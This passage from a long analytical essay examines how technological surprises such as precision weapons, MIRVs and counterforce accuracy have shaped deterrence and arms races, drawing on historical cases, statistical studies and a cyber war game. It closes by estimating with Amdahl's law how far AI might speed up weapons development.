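Most of the improvement in bombing since the Second World War had come from better aircraft and methods rather than from guidance. These reduced the number of bombs needed by a factor of 300, and laser guidance reduced it by a further factor of 30.

Only about 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the war were guided. GAO calculated that the United States dropped 85 per cent as much tonnage per day as it had averaged against Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

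GAO also found that, on average, the coalition dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for every target it destroyed. Eleven tons is equivalent to eleven of the large laser-guided bombs, whereas the manufacturers had promised one bomb for one target. GAO's figures include everything dropped on a target that was eventually destroyed, while the table counts the bombs needed for a hit. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* explains part of the gap. Cloud, smoke and even high humidity interfered with the sensors, and pilots sometimes could not tell whether a target was a tank or a truck, or whether someone had already destroyed it.

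In their summary of the Gulf War Air Power Survey (1993), the main American study of the air campaign, Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen similarly concluded that precise weapons need equally precise information about targets.

The coalition's arsenal did not persuade Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait before the bombing. Many Americans had predicted heavy casualties and another Vietnam, so he had some reason to expect that the United States would not fight, or would soon tire of fighting. The coalition was much stronger than he believed but could not prove it without fighting, which is close to Fearon's account of private information.

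The Gulf War was excellent evidence of how the weapons performed against Iraq, in open desert and after months of preparation, but weaker evidence of how they would perform in Europe. In *Desert Storm and Its Meaning*, Lambeth (1992) calls the differences between Iraq and the Warsaw Pact vast, but thinks the opening air attacks came close to a laboratory test of American methods against Soviet ones, because Iraq had Soviet air defences and used them largely in the Soviet way. Russian analysts publicly concluded that air power had become decisive and that tanks were in great danger once the enemy controlled the sky. Lambeth suspects they privately wondered whether Soviet forces would have done any better than Iraq's.

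### Why the Soviet Union could not match it

Soviet officers had described the 1991 Gulf War in advance, but their own forces had not even developed many of the weapons and bombing computers that the coalition used. Money was part of the reason, as the Soviet economy was in ruins by 1991. The state dissolved that December, and Russian generals then had to worry about who controlled the nuclear weapons and how to house their troops.

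The problems had begun earlier, however. A reconnaissance-strike complex works only if people act on information within minutes. But Soviet society discouraged initiative, and commanders had trained their subordinates to carry out drills. In the 1980s, the military press was urging junior officers to think for themselves.

Other countries found the system hard to copy too. The United States had a near-monopoly on long-range precision strike for almost two decades, Air & Space Forces Association's *Precision Strike's Evolution* reports, though many observers in the early 1990s had expected precision strike to spread quickly, according to CSBA's *Precision Strike*. Watts points to the cost of the satellites as a reason. The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into one guided by the Global Positioning System (GPS), works through cloud, and the finished weapon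 cost less than $33,000. But it depends on a constellation of satellites that only the United States could afford to keep running worldwide after the Cold War, and a rival could not capture or reverse-engineer that network as it could a bomb.

### China's new strategy in 1993

In January 1993 China's leaders told the armed forces to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions, even though they thought their region was less threatening than at any time since 1949. Fravel (2018) argues in *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity* that a war fought by other countries can reveal that the conduct of warfare has changed, as the Gulf War did for China. This gives a state with outdated forces a reason to adopt a new strategy even if nobody threatens it. Fravel also argues that Chinese generals can rewrite strategy only when the Communist Party's leaders are united enough to leave military affairs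 to them.

The second step helps explain the two-year delay. The party's leaders were divided after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. Deng Xiaoping restored agreement on economic reform during 1992, a party congress confirmed it that October, and the new strategy followed three months later.

Fravel also considers other reasons states change strategy, including an urgent threat, a change in an enemy's war plans and new interests to defend. The first two fit China poorly in 1993. Fravel thinks basic technological change drives only the richest and most advanced states to change strategy. The theorist Kenneth Waltz expected states to imitate the most successful military power. Fravel answers that this does not explain when they change, and that a weaker state may look for countermeasures instead. In the Kosovo war of 1999, for example, Serbian troops made NATO's guided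 weapons less effective by camouflaging their tanks.

The timing supports Fravel, but other things had also changed. The Soviet Union, China's main enemy for two decades, had just collapsed, and Chinese planners had begun thinking about smaller wars in the 1980s. The Gulf War probably explains the emphasis on high technology better than it explains the turn to local wars.

The new strategy led to a long build-up, with no crisis at first. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) notes that China invested in missiles and sensors intended to keep American forces, especially aircraft carriers, far from its coast. China did not change its nuclear strategy, which party leaders never delegated to the generals and which still relied on the ability to retaliate.

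### Russia's greater reliance on nuclear weapons

Russia could not afford a similar build-up in the 1990s, but it had inherited thousands of nuclear weapons. Lin compares its policy to that of the United States in the 1950s, which used nuclear weapons to make up for smaller conventional forces. The published doctrines changed as follows:

- In November 1993 Russia dropped the Soviet promise of 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.
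- In April 2000, a year after NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, it reserved the right to use them against a large-scale conventional attack in situations critical to its national security.
- In February 2010 it narrowed this to conventional attacks that threatened the very existence of the state.
- In December 2014 it kept that wording and added a role for conventional precision weapons in deterrence.
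- In November 2024 it widened the conditions to include a conventional attack that critically threatened the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

Precision weapons were only one cause of this. In 1993 Russia's army was falling apart and its allies had left, so Moscow would have relied on its nuclear arsenal even without the Gulf War. The 2000 doctrine is more closely linked to precision weapons, because Russian officers had watched NATO conduct an air campaign during the Kosovo war that they could not have stopped by conventional means. But the 2010 version became more restrictive before Russia had many precision weapons of its own, so the wording did not simply follow the military balance. Governments also publish doctrines to influence their rivals, and the 2024 revision came as Ukraine's allies were deciding whether to let it fire Western missiles into Russia.

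If Russia means what it has published, American skill with conventional weapons has made a nuclear response to a conventional war more likely, although Perry and Ogarkov had both hoped that conventional weapons would make it less likely.

### Accurate weapons and nuclear forces

In 1984 a Soviet general, F. Gontar', wrote that NATO would aim its new conventional weapons at Soviet nuclear missiles as well as at troops and airfields. This seems to conflict with FitzGerald's conclusion that Soviet officers were planning for a war that spared the superpowers' nuclear forces. The officers may have hoped for such a war without expecting NATO to spare Soviet missiles.

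In their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the fullest case that accuracy endangers nuclear forces. They estimated the chance that one American nuclear warhead would destroy a silo able to withstand 3,000 psi. Between 1985 and 2017, it rose from 54 to 74 per cent for a land-based missile and from 9 to 80 per cent for a submarine-launched missile. If an attacker aimed two submarine-launched warheads at each of 200 silos, and their errors were independent, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 figure and about 8 at the 2017 figure.

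Lieber and Press also thought nuclear forces were becoming harder to hide, because satellites, drones and other sensors could track mobile missiles. Accurate weapons need less explosive power, so a strike on these forces might kill far fewer civilians, which could make leaders more willing to order one.

Bunn and Tsipis had already answered calculations of this kind by arguing that small errors shared by many warheads can spoil an attack that looks good on average. Charles Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter gave another reply in 2016, when they examined American options against China. They thought the United States had poor prospects of keeping a significant ability to limit the damage from Chinese retaliation, since China could respond with more and better-protected missiles. Trying to keep that ability would also add to the pressure to escalate in a crisis. China has since built more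 than 300 new silos as well as more mobile missiles. Greater accuracy has damaged arms-race stability, as MIRVs did, but nobody has shown that it would let an attacker escape retaliation from a large nuclear power, though countries with only a few dozen weapons are more vulnerable.

Conventional weapons have destroyed part of a nuclear force. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones that its agents had smuggled close to the airfields in trucks. American officials estimated that the drones hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Its land-based and submarine missiles were untouched, so it could still retaliate against any nuclear attack. The result might have been different for a country that relied mainly on bombers, as the United States did in Wohlstetter's day.

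### Precision in Ukraine

The war that Russia began by invading Ukraine in February 2022 is the first long war in which both sides have had precision weapons and ways to counter them. In the summer of 2022, Ukraine used American GPS-guided rockets to destroy Russian ammunition depots. The Russians split up their depots and moved them out of range, which reduced the damage but made it harder to supply the front. Soviet officers had predicted a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wrote that dispersal would slow their advance.

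Jamming did more harm to some weapons, such as GPS-guided shells, which rely on weak signals from distant satellites that a transmitter near the target can drown out. In May 2024 *The Washington Post* reported confidential Ukrainian assessments that the share of American Excalibur shells hitting their targets had fallen below 10 per cent before Ukraine stopped using them. At that rate each hit takes more than ten shells on average, and an expensive guided shell loses most of its advantage over a cheap unguided one.

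Russia's expensive missiles also achieved less than Russia had hoped. Many Western officials had thought that hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre, would be impossible to stop. In May 2023, Ukraine used an American interceptor design from the late 1990s to make its first interception of a Kinzhal, an air-launched missile that Russia classes as hypersonic. Tracy reports that about a quarter of attempts to intercept the Kinzhal have succeeded, and that slightly more than a third of the faster Tsirkons had been shot down by the end of 2024. Most got through, but did about as much damage as ordinary missiles with similar warheads.

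The UMPK, a much simpler weapon, did better than expected. It is a kit of wings and satellite guidance that Russia fits to old Soviet bombs, which can then glide about 70 kilometres. Commentators took its first use in early 2023 as a sign that Russia was running out of missiles. But the bombs are small, give off little heat and arrive in large numbers, and Ukraine has had little success in shooting down or jamming them. Russia ordered more than 70,000 kits for 2025, enough for about 190 a day.

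Tracy concludes that combat quickly corrects both exaggerated and dismissive expectations, and that most new weapons supplement existing ways of fighting. Tracy's evidence is what officials and analysts said about four Russian weapons, so it supports conclusions about opinion better than conclusions about military effect. For example, people can come to regard glide bombs as normal while the bombs continue to destroy Ukrainian positions.

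Tracy leaves out small drones, which have spread precision most widely. A pilot wearing video goggles can fly one costing a few hundred dollars into a single vehicle or soldier. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets, yet small drones of all kinds accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. If one in five $500 drones hits its target, each hit costs $2,500, a small fraction of the price of a tank. Both armies have begun to control some drones through long fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming cannot affect.

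## Comparisons of many cases, war games and the problem of selected examples

In none of the five episodes did the alarmed state attack the rival whose weapon had alarmed it.

| | Sputnik | Missile gap | MIRVs | SDI | Precision weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarmed side** | United States | United States | Soviet Union, later also the United States | Soviet Union | Soviet Union, Russia, China |
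| **First warning** | December 1955 | December 1957 | By 1968 | 23 March 1983 | Late 1970s |
| **First demonstration** | 4 October 1957 | August 1957 (a single missile) | 1968 test flights | None | Vietnam, 1972; Gulf War, 1991 |
| **First deployment** | About 1960, as a missile | Four launchers by mid-1961 | 1970 | None | 1968 |
| **Rival's answer** | Polaris on patrol by the end of 1960 | Minuteman, October 1962 | Soviet MIRVs, 1974 | Research packages, July 1985 | China's new strategy, January 1993 |
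| **Crises or war** | Disputed link to Berlin and Cuba | Part of the background to Berlin and Cuba | None | None | None caused by the weapons |
| **Build-up** | Polaris about three years early | American plans grow from 844 missiles to 1,656 | Over 3,000 Soviet MIRV warheads on ICBMs by 1979 | Mostly on paper | Chinese missiles and sensors |
| **Alert or posture** | No immediate change | Half the bombers ready in 15 minutes, up from a third | Soviet quick-launch and mobile missiles | No change found | More Russian reliance on nuclear weapons |
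| **Negotiations** | 1958 conference on surprise attack | Summit fails in 1960; hotline and test ban in 1963 | SALT I leaves warheads free; START I limits them | No deal at Reykjavik; missile treaty in 1987 | European forces treaty goes ahead in 1990 |

The actual dates do not fit the scheme neatly. Guided bombs had already destroyed bridges in North Vietnam before Soviet officers began to write about the danger, so the demonstration came before the warning. Sputnik and the missile gap involved the same rocket, the same two governments and overlapping years, so they hardly count as separate tests.

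Five cases are too few to show what usually happens. Political scientists have studied many more cases, but those were arms races and attacks on nuclear programmes, not technological surprises.

### Do arms races end in war?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace published a study of 99 disputes between great powers. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those 28 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

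Wallace calculated how fast each side's military strength had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates together. Rapid growth on one side can produce a high score, although a high score was meant to show rapid growth on both. If one state's forces grow by 30 per cent a year and the other's by 3 per cent, the product is 90, about the same as when both grow by 9.5 per cent. Critics also objected that Wallace split the world wars into separate pairs of states, so that two wars supplied most of the evidence. The pairs included the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was nearly over.

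Paul Diehl repeated the count in 1983 with a different index and a revised list of disputes. In one version, 3 of 13 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (23 per cent), compared with 9 of 73 others (12 per cent). If arms races made no difference, chance would produce three or more wars among the 13 about one time in four. Diehl concluded that there was no clear relationship between arms races and war, and pointed out that most of the wars had begun without an arms race.

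Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by testing the rival measures on several sets of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant every time, and dropping the controversial pairs from the world wars made little difference. With Diehl's own index and a list of 257 disputes, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 per cent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 per cent). Diehl had found almost the same rate after arms races, but had only 13 cases, so the gap could easily have been due to chance. Chance is a very unlikely explanation with 53 cases, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about sample size.

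Even a solid correlation between arms races and war does not show that one causes the other. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) examined whether the link was direct, indirect or spurious. Two states that expect to fight each other will both buy weapons and, quite often, go to war, so the expectation could explain both.

All these counts also start from disputes, so they leave out any arms race that prevented one. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and 100 do not. Racing deters so well that only 10 of the racing pairs ever have a dispute, and 3 of those go to war. Among the other pairs, 50 have disputes, and 5 of those go to war. A researcher who looks only at disputes would find a war rate of 30 per cent after arms races and 10 per cent without them, and would conclude that racing is dangerous, even though it prevented two wars.

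Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, dealt with the problem of selected examples by identifying arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 whether or not a dispute followed. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely, and they saw no sign that the races deterred anyone. They also modelled the start of disputes separately from escalation to war, in case hostility explained both the arming and the fighting. That helps, but hostility is hard to measure, and I doubt any model of this kind removes its effect completely.

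These results count against the idea that build-ups generally keep the peace. They apply poorly to the Cold War, because most of the great-power wars in the data happened before nuclear weapons existed, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran an arms race for four decades without fighting each other.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

In Fearon's theory, a sudden gain by a rival, such as its first nuclear weapon, tempts a state to attack early. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so if they had already fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policies diverged. Neither the prospect of military retaliation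 nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter them.

The individual cases fit that last finding less well. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, President Kennedy's government considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in the early 1960s, and its options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. It held back partly because the military consequences looked too serious. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute, and Indian officials worried about foreign condemnation. Perhaps fear of the consequences stops some governments from ordering a strike but not from planning one. The retaliation in these data would have come from states without nuclear weapons, so the finding is weak evidence about whether a second-strike force deters.

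Governments have been far more cautious about attacking nuclear-armed states. Soviet leaders considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the 1969 border crisis, and some Americans called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, but neither country attacked. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they missed.

In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps applied their results to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. They thought an attack was less likely than press coverage implied, mainly because Iran had never fought a war directly with Israel or the United States. They also doubted that bombing would work, since Iran had dispersed its facilities, might have hidden others and had the expertise to rebuild.

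Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, Iran had still not told inspectors what had happened to the sites or the near-bomb-grade uranium stored there, as Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution*. By August 2026, a new five-month American and Israeli campaign had badly damaged key sites, but Iran might still have had enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs if it were processed further, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). In September President Trump was threatening to hit another site, Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

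The doubts about effectiveness have held up better than the forecast. However, Israel and Iran had fired missiles directly at each other in 2024, so by 2025 they had the history of violence they lacked in 2012.

Iran was also much weaker than its attackers. *Unfair Fights*, a study of states facing rivals that seek nuclear weapons, finds that preventive conflict is most likely when the state seeking the weapons is much weaker than its rival. Rivals close to parity were not particularly prone to it, although many theorists had thought them especially dangerous. The superpowers were far closer to parity than Iran and the United States, at least from the late 1960s, so the five episodes probably understate the danger of preventive conflict for a weak state developing a powerful weapon.

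Counting only air raids would also miss most preventive attacks on nuclear programmes. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* introduces a dataset of these attacks from 1942 to 2023. The attacks have become more common, and assassination is the most frequent method, ahead of airstrikes and sabotage.

### A secret weapon in a war game

Historical data include few cases of secret weapons, and the states that had them differed from other states in many ways. In a war game, researchers can give a secret weapon to some players at random. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway and Thailand.

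Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of a country whose neighbour had equal forces, including nuclear ones. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region, took over the region and threatened to use nuclear weapons to keep it. In the second, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

Some teams learned that they had a cyber "exploit", a way into the neighbour's nuclear command system. It was very likely to stop the neighbour from launching, but nobody knew for how long. Some teams learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them, which the researchers called a vulnerability.

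| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability fired, though they should have been the quickest to do so if fear of losing one's weapons leads to a first strike. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more careful, some because they doubted that their own weapons would work.

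The exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Of the 43 teams that wrote about destroying or disabling the neighbour's nuclear forces, 39 planned to use a cyber attack, 19 of them in combination with other attacks such as air strikes. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans. The descriptions of the exploit and the vulnerability contained almost identical warnings about uncertainty, but players took the warnings about their own vulnerability more seriously.

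Vulnerability created a different danger, because some teams responded to it by giving lower commanders the authority to launch or by proposing to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on the command system succeeded, even if no nuclear attack had occurred.

Only about 9 per cent of the second-scenario games, or roughly ten teams, included nuclear use. If about half the teams had an exploit and it made no difference, the chance that all the teams that used nuclear weapons would come from the half with the exploit is less than 1 in 500, so the exploit very probably mattered. The gap in alerts in the first scenario is much weaker evidence, because with groups of about 29 teams it could easily be due to chance.

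The researchers assigned the exploit to teams at random, so the teams that had it were not more hostile to begin with. This is the game's great advantage over the statistics on arms races. But the researchers deliberately made the exploit stronger than any real one is likely to be, no opponent responded to the teams' moves, and only 16 per cent of the players described themselves as nuclear experts. The game is good evidence that a secret advantage can make people overconfident, but it can't be used to estimate how often a real cabinet would use nuclear weapons.

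The game also shifts attention to the side with the weapon. Most of the evidence on Sputnik and the missile gap concerns the frightened side, but the clearest parallel to the game comes from September 1961. Carl Kaysen sketched a plan for a first strike that month, after American officials had discovered how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

### Why these five?

People remember the five episodes because they caused alarm, which makes them a biased sample for judging the effects of technological surprises. Alarm produces speeches, commissions and new weapons programmes, so in this sample such responses will look like the normal results of a surprise. Advances that a rival never noticed, or dealt with quietly, are much less likely to be included in any list of surprises.

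None of the five episodes ended in nuclear war, either, but this is less reassuring than it seems. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, all five would still have passed safely 59 per cent of the time. Even at 45 per cent each, the chance would have been 1 in 20. The record can therefore rule out only very large risks, and it rules out less than these figures suggest because they treat the episodes as independent, when in fact they overlapped. A longer list would be of limited help, because if a surprise had led to nuclear war, few historians might have survived to record it.

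The bias towards alarm is easier to correct, by looking at an important advance that caused little of it.

### Tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles

Long and Green (2015, *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*) use declassified documents and interviews to argue that the US Navy could follow many of the Soviet missile submarines that outside experts thought were safely hidden.

The method worked because a layer of the ocean can trap sound and carry it hundreds of miles. Sound slows as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises, and it bends towards the layer where it is slowest. The Navy placed hydrophones, or underwater microphones, to listen to this layer. Early Soviet missiles had a short range, so submarines based in the western Soviet Union had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. The hydrophones gave a submarine's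 rough position, and an American submarine then found it and followed it, sometimes for its whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the submarines they were trailing.

In the 1970s new Soviet submarines carried missiles that could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. These waters were too shallow for long-distance listening, and the Soviet navy could protect them. The Americans responded with sensitive sonar towed by ships, hydrophones they could lay at short notice and, reportedly, taps on Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling confident that the US Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice.

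Mobile missiles on land were harder targets. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the truck-mounted Topol, a US presidential directive ordered urgent work on ways to attack such missiles and set a standard of being able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of them. A Topol travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and radio messages among them could reveal its location. American planners also wanted a stealthy drone to watch the missiles continuously, but the Cold War ended before it was ready.

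Even after an attacker found a mobile launcher, it could move before the warheads arrived. A 1988 analysis concluded that the Air Force could cut the time needed to re-aim ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes. Re-aiming and a half-hour flight would still give a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour enough time to get 28 kilometres away. Unless someone tracked it throughout, the attacker would have to spread warheads over a large area.

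Long and Green do not claim that an American first strike would have succeeded. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, admires the research but expects sceptics to object to how often it relies on words such as "likely", "suggestive" and "could have". The objection is fair for the mobile missiles, where much of the evidence is circumstantial. The evidence on submarines is stronger because it includes the collisions and the testimony of senior officers.

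This advance threatened the Soviet second-strike force more directly than Sputnik threatened the American one, but it caused no public panic and did not become an election issue. A spy ring inside the US Navy partly revealed the secret to Moscow, and Soviet behaviour suggests that the leadership took the threat seriously. It kept submarines in defended home waters, a change of posture like those in the table, so a surprise can affect deterrence without alarming the public. The United States did not attack, even though it had a secret advantage of the sort that emboldened players in the war game. Its leaders may have been cautious by temperament, but they also still faced hundreds of Soviet missiles in silos.

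The comparison remains lopsided because the public record covers advances that caused alarm but not those kept secret. For example, an official history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, devotes two pages to the agency's work against Soviet mobile missiles, but the government blacked out both pages before releasing the history.

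## How far AI shortens weapons development

American engineers had most of the technology for MIRVs by 1962, but the first missiles to carry them did not enter service until 1970. AI might have saved some of those eight years. It already speeds up calculation, coding and some kinds of research. There is much less evidence that it speeds up building weapons, test-firing them or training soldiers to use them.

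### A ten-year programme

Suppose a weapon takes ten years to develop, including three years of design. If AI makes design ten times faster, that stage takes 0.3 years, but the whole programme still takes 7.3. Even if design were instant, the programme would take seven years.

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

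1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If design takes up 30% of a ten-year programme (*f* = 0.3) and AI makes design 10 times faster (*s* = 10), the whole programme runs only 1.37 times faster. To finish in three years, the other seven years of work would have to be done in 2.7, or about 2.6 times faster.

The table shows an invented division of the ten years among all the steps. It generously counts all research and simulation as computer work.

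| Step | Years now | Design ten times faster | All computer work ten times faster | Physical steps also twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Design | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Simulation | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Prototype | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Production | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Total** | **10** | **7.3** | **5.5** | **3** |

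If testing cannot take less than two years, prototype, production and training must go six times faster to reach the same total.

In real programmes the steps overlap and repeat, because a failed test sends engineers back to the design. AI can therefore shorten the physical work by reducing the number of tests needed, even if each test takes as long as before. Suppose the two years of testing consist of eight flights, three months apart. If better simulation finds enough faults in advance to make four of the flights unnecessary, testing takes one year.

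### Research

Some of the best measurements come from research on AI itself. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. In each of eight AI research tasks, the model being tested decided what to try and drew conclusions from the results, while the same separate coding model did the programming in every run. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the baseline.

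The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, though this figure is uncertain because there were so few tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration.

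Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which weapons research often lacks. If the factor of 2.3 did apply to the year of research in the example, it would save about seven months.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research its own model, Claude, carries out. Claude led about 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. Claude models rated how far AI had automated about 15,000 tasks from Anthropic's internal records, and they rated none as fully autonomous.

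A share of the work doesn't measure time saved, and Claude was in effect evaluating itself. Anthropic was more cautious about speed that August, when it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Estimates differ on how much research as a whole speeds up when staff work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research takes this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times faster, and guesses that five times would be enough.

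In Amdahl's formula, Anthropic's figure implies that the work AI can speed up takes 51 per cent of the time, and Redwood's implies 63 per cent. A modest disagreement about that share thus becomes an eightfold disagreement about how much faster the staff must get. (Both sides have more complicated models in mind, but the sum shows why such forecasts differ so widely.)

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and weapons laboratories usually release even less.

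### Design and simulation

In May 2026 a claim circulated that Chinese scientists had used AI to cut the development time of some weapons from years to months. The claim traces back to a South China Morning Post article of 27 May about a much smaller result. *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, a summary by the Mexican university observatory Observatorio Global UDLAP, describes the research behind the article.

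Engineers at Chongqing University built a system called ChatBearing, which combines language models with engineering software and a database of bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn with little friction. It cut the time to design a bearing from several hours to under three minutes and reduced the bearings' total weight. The engineers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on drivetrains for electric vehicles. They published the results in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of defence engineering.

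The engineers measured the time it takes to design one component, and a weapon has many others. If a helicopter has 100 bearings and ChatBearing saves four hours on each, the total saving is 400 hours, or ten weeks of one engineer's work. That is useful, but it will not cut development time from years to months. According to the summary, most language models cannot be used on the isolated, classified networks where Chinese engineers design weapons, so much of this work is still exploratory.

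The gains in simulation can be far larger. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, cite FourCastNet, an AI weather model that its developers reported ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. If computers double in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would take about 23 years to match that gain.

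Generous and colleagues chose weather because it involves the same kind of complex physics as modern weapons. But such a model learns from past data, and while weather forecasters have decades of daily records, the designer of a new missile may have data from only a handful of flights. The model could be least reliable where the new weapon differs most from old ones.

They also report that AI had predicted nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds by about 2023. At the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year, finding that many would have taken 160 years. New materials matter for hypersonic missiles, tank armour and stealth aircraft, but a laboratory still has to make a predicted material and test whether it is useful before a factory can build armour from it.

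### Prototypes, tests, production and training

ITBear's *AI赋能科研新突破* (2026) reports that AI has made computing about a thousand times more efficient at a Beijing institute that applies AI to science, and has cut the time from the first idea for a rocket engine to its physical validation to two weeks. These figures come from a news report, not a published measurement. If they are accurate, AI has already shortened some prototype work considerably, but an engine that passes a first test still has to work repeatedly and fit inside a missile.

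ITBear also reported in July 2026 that AI had led the design and manufacture of a rocket at Carnegie Mellon University, and that the rocket then flew successfully. The flight does not show how much time AI saved.

China's armed forces seem to want quick prototypes. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examines their published requests for AI systems, including tools for making and detecting deepfakes. Most of the requests had small budgets and short schedules, often three to six months, which CSET takes as a sign of experimentation. Suppliers may not meet these schedules, or may not deliver at all.

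Public evidence that AI speeds up weapons development is weakest for testing and production. American programmes show how long this work can take. Generous and colleagues note that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American class to carry nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. These programmes began before today's AI, so their schedules do not rule out a speed-up from AI.

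Most of the evidence on training concerns plans. Defense One (2025) reported that the Chinese military hopes to use language models to write realistic exercises using a fraction of the time and manpower now needed. That would help the officers who prepare exercises more than the soldiers who carry them out. Experts told Desmarais (2026) that the true extent of China's military AI was unclear, despite the country's public displays of drones and robot dogs.

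### Software weapons

AI saves much more time when most of the work happens on a computer. Suppose an update to a drone's guidance takes ten weeks, eight for writing and checking code and two for field trials. If AI speeds up the writing and checking tenfold, the update takes 2.8 weeks.

An attack on software needs no factory, and an attacker can rehearse it on a copy of the target program. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence published that June by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to turn software flaws into working attacks, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. Epoch found the practical gain in discovering flaws unclear.

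An analyst who had extended the trend would have expected this ability around November 2026, so its arrival seven months earlier was a surprise in timing. Seven months would have mattered little for an early ICBM force, which took years to build, but an attacker can use a software exploit on the day it works. Anthropic gave some defenders a head start by releasing the model first to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

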